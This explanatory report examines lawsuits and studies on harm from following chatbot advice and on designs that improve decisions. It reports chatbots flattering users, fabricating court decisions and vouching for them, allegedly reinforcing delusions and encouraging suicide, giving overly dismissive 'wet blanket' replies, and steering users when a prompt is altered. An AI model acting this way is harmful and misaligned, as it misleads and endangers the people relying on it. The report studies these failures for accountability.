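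The 76,000 a day are conversations, and the number of people involved is unknown. They could be 76,000 new users each day, or a far smaller group who return daily with the same delusion and are each in much greater danger. Anthropic found that these conversations most often involve people who seek guidance repeatedly, but the researchers looked at each conversation separately and could not follow a user from one to the next.

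## Harm after following a chatbot's instructions

Anthropic's researchers could see conversations that might lead to harm, but rarely what happened afterwards. Doctors and courts know that someone fell ill, lost money or died, but have to work out whether a chatbot's advice caused it.

### What it takes to show cause

An investigator has to establish what the chatbot told the person to do, that the person did it, and that the harm would not have happened otherwise. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a nurse that a clinic's job offer is legally binding. She resigns from her hospital, and the clinic withdraws the offer. The chat log shows what the chatbot told her, and her resignation letter shows what she did. But if she had already promised her sister that she would resign that week whatever happened, the chatbot's mistake made no difference.

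The hardest part to establish is usually what would have happened without the chatbot's instructions, because a single case has no comparison group. Investigators have to infer this from the person's earlier plans, the other influences on them, and how unusual the action was. If hardly anyone would do something on their own, something probably prompted it.

### Single wrong answers

The best-known medical case is a poisoning that three doctors described in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. A 60-year-old man worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. According to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, he arrived at an emergency department hallucinating and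 claiming that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromism, a condition common in the early 20th century, when people took bromide as a sedative. He recovered after treatment.

The doctors have strong evidence of what he did, but they never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* points out. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. That makes his account plausible, but bromide can replace chloride in cleaning products, so he may have taken a correct answer about cleaning and applied it to his diet. Few people would think of eating bromide on their own, which suggests that he would not have done so without the chatbot. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises headlines for sensationalising a less dramatic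 report. The Jerusalem Post quoted OpenAI's reply that its terms rule out using ChatGPT to treat any health condition and that it trains its models to encourage people to seek professional advice.

One case of a small financial loss is much better documented. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

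Moffatt had a screenshot of the reply and proof of the purchase. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have taken the last-minute flight knowing it would cost full price, so all three parts of the case were strong. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rules. The tribunal rejected both arguments and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

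In the third case, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to find precedents for a client who was suing the airline Avianca. ChatGPT generated several fake court decisions, and when he asked whether one of them was real, it replied that it was. A colleague filed them in court. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The lawyers gave the court copies of the conversation, and they very likely would not have cited those decisions without ChatGPT. The link between ChatGPT and the fine is weaker. The judge wrote that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the mistake promptly, but they stood by the decisions after the other side could not find them. OpenAI was not a party to the case, and ChatGPT already warned users that it might produce incorrect information.

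More serious claims about single pieces of advice are now in court. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His claim depends on showing that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the chatbot, which is hard to prove because many people delay care anyway.

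### Deaths after long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, according to a summary of his parents' complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him harmful information, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened.

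OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says in a court filing that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

The evidence of what ChatGPT wrote is strong because OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. OpenAI (2025) later reported that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. Both sides could be quoting accurately, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still write dangerous replies in between.

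The evidence of what would have happened otherwise is much weaker. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, but they may also have made him more vulnerable to what it wrote. The answer also depends on what ChatGPT is compared with. He might have been just as lonely with no chatbot, but a chatbot that ended the conversation or alerted an adult might have saved him. The comparison with a safer chatbot is more relevant because his parents claim that the design was defective.

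The alleged instructions in *Gavalas v. Google* were much more elaborate. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025. His family claims its tone changed after he started using its voice feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. They allege that he came to believe Gemini was conscious and was his wife, and that it sent him on missions to free it. On one, he allegedly went armed to a site near Miami airport to intercept a truck, which never came. He later died by suicide. His father, who says Gemini encouraged the suicide, sued in federal court in California on March 4, 2026.

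Google responds that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. It also says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

If the messages are as his father describes, the missions are the strongest evidence that the chatbot influenced what he did. He might have developed a delusion without it, but he is unlikely to have gone to a particular building to meet a particular truck without being told about them. His death is harder to attribute to the chatbot, because severe delusions can lead to suicide whatever started them.

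Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that people, including his mother, were plotting against him. He had posted parts of the conversations online, so some of what ChatGPT told him is public. But agreeing with a delusion is different from telling someone to act on it, and the estates would still have to show that he would not have become violent without that agreement. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

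In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg let the lawsuit by Soelberg's estate continue. According to Courthouse News, OpenAI had asked him to dismiss or pause it because of the similar case in state court, but he doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. His ruling did not address whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

### How the long cases differ

The families in these cases describe similar events. Someone starts using a chatbot for homework or company, talks to it for weeks or months, and withdraws from other people. The chatbot agrees with a belief that grows more extreme, or with a wish to die. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a suit over the death of a 23-year-old, the family alleges that ChatGPT isolated him and made him dependent on it, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates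 Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the allegations in the California cases include claims that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

Long conversations may reinforce a user's false beliefs. A language model bases each reply on the earlier conversation, so a false belief affirmed in one reply can carry over into later ones. The user may then treat those replies as confirmation and go a little further. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

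The bromide poisoning and the Air Canada case happened without any such process. Each person asked a sensible question and acted in good faith on the answer or a misreading of it. A correct fact or a clear warning at the right moment would probably have prevented the harm. In a long conversation, by contrast, the user may already have seen many warnings, as OpenAI says Raine had, and a friend who might have objected may no longer know what is going on.

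The similarity between the complaints is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few groups of lawyers wrote many of them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before it helped to file four more in October 2026. Lawyers look for clients whose stories fit a legal theory they already know how to argue, and they quote the worst messages.

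If every allegation about Gemini is true, the Gavalas case would show that a chatbot can have an enormous influence on a vulnerable person without anyone having planned it. It would not establish control as defined here, because one man's obedience can't show that the model could reliably move other people to the same actions, and nobody has shown that the model or Google had chosen an outcome for him.

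### Product or service

Most of the families rely on product liability. Under strict product liability, a company must pay for harm caused by its defective product even if the company was careful, whereas a negligence claim requires proof that it was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

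OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. Whether it is a service or a product was still central to 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco on December 1, 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026), the February order that brought the first of these lawsuits together, covered about a dozen, including *Raine*.

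An earlier ruling offers a possible compromise. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge's reasoning that the app is a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

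This distinction may help families in cases involving long conversations more than people who acted on one wrong answer. Failing to end a dangerous conversation is arguably a defect in the app, while a bad suggestion about salt is closer to the ideas in a book, which courts have generally been reluctant to treat as a defective product.

A company may also owe less to the victims of a user's crime. Three lawsuits concern the 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

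That defence gets weaker once somebody has warned the company of a danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing. The woman obtained this order without having to wait for an injury and then prove what had caused it.

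### Warnings, children and regulators

Companies often point to warnings in their terms of use. A warning works only if people see it in time and understand what it applies to, and someone asking a chatbot about salt is unlikely to see a sentence in the terms. Such a warning is also hard to reconcile with advertising that presents the chatbot as reliable.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix list dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice among the harms alleged. Florida had sued in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another suit in October under consumer protection law. A state suing over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death, which is the weakest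 part of the families' cases.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue. The parents of a 13-year-old girl are suing Google under this law, alleging that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress (*Emma v. Google*, a 2026 page by the family's lawyers at EdTech Law Center). She used Gemini through Google search on a school laptop, so the court may have to decide whether Gemini counts as a companion chatbot when used that way.

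Rules that protect only children would not cover many of the people in these lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the California cases, based on the plaintiffs' own motion. Five involved deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act can ban AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if the system was not designed to distort people's behaviour, so a regulator need not prove that the company intended harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever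 is higher.

An unintentional mistake about fares or salt would not fall under this ban, but a hidden instruction to push customers towards a worse pension might if the losses were large enough. The EU's new product liability directive is more relevant to mistakes. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, and lets courts presume a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But according to its preamble, information is not a product, so European courts may face the same argument about ideas and defects as American courts.

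### Why cases cannot give a rate

Lawsuits show that a kind of harm may be possible, but not how common it is. People sue after something terrible has happened, and only if they know about the conversations and can find a lawyer. Mathias Habib died in Lebanon in April 2026, aged 15, and his father waited three months for information from the investigators who had the boy's devices. Other families may never see the messages. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, because they have no reason to go to court.

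Chatbots have so many users that some deaths will follow conversations with them by coincidence. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died at that rate, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Thirty-three lawsuits can't show whether the actual number is higher or lower than it would be without ChatGPT. A 1% increase would mean more than 1,000 additional deaths a year, but it would be very hard to see in national statistics.

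A chatbot could also cause many deaths without any one family being able to prove it. Suppose 100 people in a vulnerable group would die in a year without a chatbot, and 120 die with it. If the chatbot saved nobody, it caused 20 deaths. But on these numbers alone, the chance that it caused any particular death is 20 in 120, or one in six. Civil courts usually require a chance of more than one in two. A family would need evidence about the individual, such as messages that changed the person's plan, to show that the chance was higher in their case.

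Surveys that ask people whether they have lost money by following AI advice have similar problems when used to estimate how often this happens. Respondents have to decide what caused the loss. If the nurse buys a fund that a chatbot recommended and the whole market falls, she may blame the chatbot, although a human adviser might have recommended the same fund. Such surveys often count losses without gains, and seldom ask people who took human advice the same question. Some come from companies that sell human advice and benefit from alarming results. A useful survey would report how it chose its respondents, the exact wording of its questions, and the gains and losses of similar people who had not used AI.

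## Ways of giving advice that improve decisions

Showing people the reasons for an AI's advice can help them judge it, but not always. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. People can quickly check a finished sudoku, for example, but not an explanation of why a pension fund suits a particular saver.

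Also in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before they could accept the advice, such as having them commit to their own answer first. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones. Researchers have since tested similar methods with chatbots, as well as some that require a conversation.

### Before the advice

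People who work on a problem alone before getting advice can compare the advice with their own ideas. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 people in the US. Participants read documents about chemical contamination in a town and wrote an essay recommending what to do. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments. The researchers varied how much time participants had and when they could use a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

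| Access to the chatbot | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With half an hour, people who started alone and got the chatbot later scored about a point higher than people who had it from the beginning. With ten minutes, they scored lower. This reversal is statistically significant, but none of the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes was significant by itself. Late access didn't raise scores above those of people with no chatbot, but it did make essays less one-sided, with a bias score of 3.42 compared with 4.41.

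Thinking first therefore takes time, and people who don't have enough of it may do worse. The method suits a job offer that the nurse has a week to consider, but not chest pain. It can also fail when people have time. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three ways of forcing people to think failed to reduce the AI's influence. People who know they will get a second chance may also not try very hard at first, which may have happened with the kidney specialists in the GPT-5 trial.

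Before giving advice, the chatbot can also ask for facts that the user has left out. Better questions might have prevented some of the loss in the Oxford trial. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes Wayfinding AI, a Google chatbot trained to ask such questions. In a randomised comparison, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both Wayfinding AI and the ordinary Gemini model it was based on. They rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better tailored to their situation.

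Asking questions delays the answer. Google's team reduced the delay by showing the best answer so far in a panel beside the questions, but a worried patient may read the panel and ignore the questions. The researchers measured ratings rather than decisions, and told participants not to act on what they read, so the experiment shows that people will put up with questions but not that the questions lead to better choices.

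### With the advice

A chatbot can tell people how sure it is. This is useful only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the nurse is 70% sure of one while the chatbot is 90% sure of the other. If both are calibrated and their errors are independent, the chance that the chatbot is right is

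0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%.

If the chatbot were only 60% sure, the chance would be 39%. So she should side with whoever is more confident. But her own confidence may be unreliable, because access to a chatbot can make people surer even when its answers are wrong.

Getting people to weigh advice properly may also improve accuracy less than one might expect. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, although they gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. A simulated decision rule that adjusted this weight to how trustworthy the AI was added about 2.6 points with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.

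Users may find an AI's record on similar questions easier to understand than a percentage beside each answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recommends showing users where the AI has been right and wrong in each subject while they worked with it. In its quiz experiment, people alone got just over a third of the answers right, and people working with AIs got 81.7%. Picking the best AI for every question would have scored about 75%. People working with a much stronger AI can therefore outperform it, though they gave an answer neither AI had suggested only 7.7% of the time.

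Giving people reasons for and against the AI's advice should help them notice when it is wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people had to consider why the AI might be wrong. They relied less on wrong advice but often found the exercise frustrating. A convincing argument for the wrong answer can also mislead someone who would otherwise have accepted the right one.

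Specific warnings seem to work much better than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists a randomised trial in which a warning that AI can make mistakes lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of the false information they then read. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed the manipulative tactics in a chatbot's messages. People's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal with the interface and 15.3 points without it. In the index-fund experiment, disclosing the adviser's interest had a far smaller effect. However, a bank that steers its customers is unlikely to install such a tool, so someone else would have to supply it.

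### When the adviser stays silent

A chatbot could say "I don't know", or give advice only when it is likely to help. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes a system that gives advice only if the expected benefit outweighs the demand on the person's attention. Designers often assume that when the AI gives no advice, people will decide as they would have without it.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians decided whether to treat hospital patients with breathing problems for pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. An AI gave a score for each disease. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced its wrong scores with a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the decisions for which the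 AI's score was wrong or would have been withheld.

| | Right decisions | Needed treatment but didn't get it | Got treatment without needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's advice shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's advice withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Silence prevented the unnecessary treatments but not the missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed they understood that silence was not an opinion, but some may still have taken it to mean that the patient didn't have the disease. Clinicians who had used similar tools before recovered all the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice, while the others recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. That comparison is exploratory, but it suggests training might help.

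A real chatbot would be worse than this system at choosing which answers to withhold, because it would have to estimate which ones are wrong. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong score and very few right ones.

### After the advice

For a choice that is hard to reverse, a second person can help, preferably one who hasn't seen the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues tested a simple version of this, in which a person and an AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. Across ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with an explanation, and worse in three. In those three, people were judging whether hotel reviews were fake. On their own they did barely better than chance, so they made poor tiebreakers.

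The method was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. On those figures, it is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time.

The second person has to step in in 22% to 49% of cases, which costs money, but an organisation can save its best people for this role. When the first person was among the less accurate, an expert tiebreaker raised accuracy by 17 points more than AI advice did. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining answers people had already given, so the tiebreakers didn't know they were settling a disagreement.

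The evidence for adding a delay is weaker. Most of the influence in the persuasion experiments had faded months later, but nobody measured how much had faded by the next morning. The harm a delay can do also depends on the decision. If the nurse asks a chatbot to write her resignation letter, it could suggest that she wait a day and talk to her sister before sending it, but it should never suggest waiting to someone with signs of a stroke.

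### Dividing the cases

Sometimes the best design is to let the AI or the person decide alone, without advice. If an organisation knows how accurate the AI, the person and the two together are on each kind of case, it can assign each kind to whichever is most accurate. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases of three kinds.

| | Cases | AI alone | Person alone | Person with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
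| Routine | 600 | 97% | 88% | 92% |
| Mixed | 300 | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| Unusual | 100 | 50% | 75% | 68% |

People who get AI advice on every case make 878 correct decisions, and the AI makes 872 when it decides every case. The total is 915 when the AI decides the routine cases and people decide the rest, with AI advice on the mixed cases and without it on the unusual ones.

This works only if the clinic can recognise the kind of case in advance. Confidence alone was not a good enough guide in Shi and colleagues' experiment. A known difference is a more promising guide, such as information that only the person or only the AI has, as in the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues. People who see only unusual cases may also lose the skill they need to judge them.

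However accurate an AI is, it should decide alone only where mistakes are easy to find and undo and the answer doesn't depend on somebody's own values. It could sort a hospital's invoices, but it shouldn't decide whether a nurse changes jobs, even if it predicts her satisfaction well. It should neither decide nor advise where its advice makes people's decisions worse and nobody has found a way to prevent that.

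A single decision can also be divided into smaller questions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for a court ruling against an absent defendant met each legal requirement. The AI alone was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, but people who had its help generally did better than either and caught most of its mistakes. One likely reason is that a narrow claim about a document is easier to check than a verdict on the whole case.

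An AI could also adapt to the person. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combines two models, one that builds people's trust by tending to agree with them and one that is good at correcting their errors. This raised the joint accuracy of people and AI by up to 9% compared with a standard AI. But a model that agrees with users to win their trust is close to being sycophantic, so it would need careful testing on questions where the user is confident and wrong.

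### Changing the model

These remedies leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train it to give better advice. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which Claude gave personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Anthropic therefore trained Claude on invented relationship problems that copied the ways real users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail.

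Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which an older model had flattered the user. The flattery appeared as the new models' own earlier words, which made it harder for them to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, since much else changed between the versions. Another Claude model graded the responses, and nobody measured what users did.

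A model that becomes less flattering can also become more discouraging. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are too dismissive or moralising. A chatbot that talks everyone out of changing jobs would help the nurse no more than a flattering one, and a developer who measured only flattery would miss the problem.

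Removing users' approval from training may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of open models. The largest increase generally came when developers trained a model to imitate example replies, which happens before it learns from ratings. Later training can still increase sycophancy, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that developers prevent this by forbidding any increase in agreement with the user's stance, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to what normal training would have produced.

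A bigger change is to reward advice based on how it turns out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained small Llama models to advise shoppers. With the usual method, a simulated customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation. With the new method, the customer rated it only after another model had simulated what would happen next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacked the 8K screen they needed.

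The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a particular requirement. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the maximum at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
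| Satisfaction afterwards (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the chatbots at first, although one chatbot left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer could not have identified that chatbot from immediate ratings.

The method requires a believable simulation of what happens after the advice. This is easy when the outcome is whether a television has an 8K screen, but very hard when it is how a change of job turns out. Developers could instead ask real users months later how things went, and Anthropic has suggested following up with people who received guidance. But without a comparison group, developers who rewarded a model for users' later satisfaction might be rewarding it for advising people who would have been fine anyway.

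### A worked check

Suppose the nurse's hospital wants to offer its staff a chatbot to help them choose between two pension options. It recruits 3,000 people and randomly gives half the chatbot and half the usual leaflet. Independent actuaries work out which option is better for each person, without knowing who had the chatbot. A month later, the hospital looks up which option each person registered. Everyone then receives the actuaries' recommendation while they can still change their choice.

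Before the trial, the hospital decides to deploy the chatbot only if it raises the share of right choices by at least 5 percentage points and saves staff money overall.

| Staff | Share of staff | Chatbot alone | With the leaflet | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pension | 80% | 92% | 62% | 74% |
| Pensions from earlier jobs too | 20% | 42% | 52% | 44% |
| Everyone | 100% | 82% | 60% | 68% |

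The chatbot meets the first condition, with a gain of 8 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 11.4). But it seems to harm people who have pensions from earlier jobs. With only 300 of them in each group, the loss could be anything from almost nothing to 16 points. The accuracy formula suggests why the estimated loss is so large. If people are equally likely to switch to the chatbot's answer whether it is right or wrong, those with one pension switched in 40% of disagreements, and those with pensions from earlier jobs switched in 80%. The second group probably felt less able to judge the advice, so they followed it more often even though it was worse in their cases.

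Suppose a wrong choice costs someone with one pension £2,000 on average and costs someone with several pensions £30,000. For every 1,000 staff, the chatbot prevents 96 mistakes among those with one pension, saving £192,000, and causes 16 among those with several, costing £480,000. Staff make 80 fewer mistakes but lose £288,000 overall, so the chatbot fails the second condition.

The hospital should therefore limit who uses the chatbot. The chatbot could begin by asking users whether they have earlier pensions and refer those who do to a human adviser. If the question fails to identify a tenth of these people, their extra mistakes cost £48,000, and the chatbot still saves £144,000 per 1,000 staff. The hospital should test this version too, because people may misread a referral just as the clinicians misread silence.

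The hospital also needs to know what would happen if somebody changed the system prompt. In a separate experiment with invented pensions, it tells the chatbot to promote the worse option, and the share of people with one pension who choose correctly falls from 74% to 40%. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore change the decisions of at least a third of these people. The hospital should keep control of the prompt, record every change, and refuse any supplier that won't allow this.

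Finally, the hospital should withdraw the chatbot if its accuracy falls below about 75%, which it can check by running the chatbot on 500 standard cases whenever the model or prompt changes. Staff with one pension are right 62% of the time on their own. If they keep switching to the chatbot's answer in 40% of disagreements, their gain is 0.4 times the chatbot's lead over them, so the chatbot must be right about 75% of the time to keep the gain above 5 points. The hospital should also remeasure the switching rate every year, because if staff come to trust the chatbot more, its good advice will help more of them, but a bad update will also do more harm before anyone notices.
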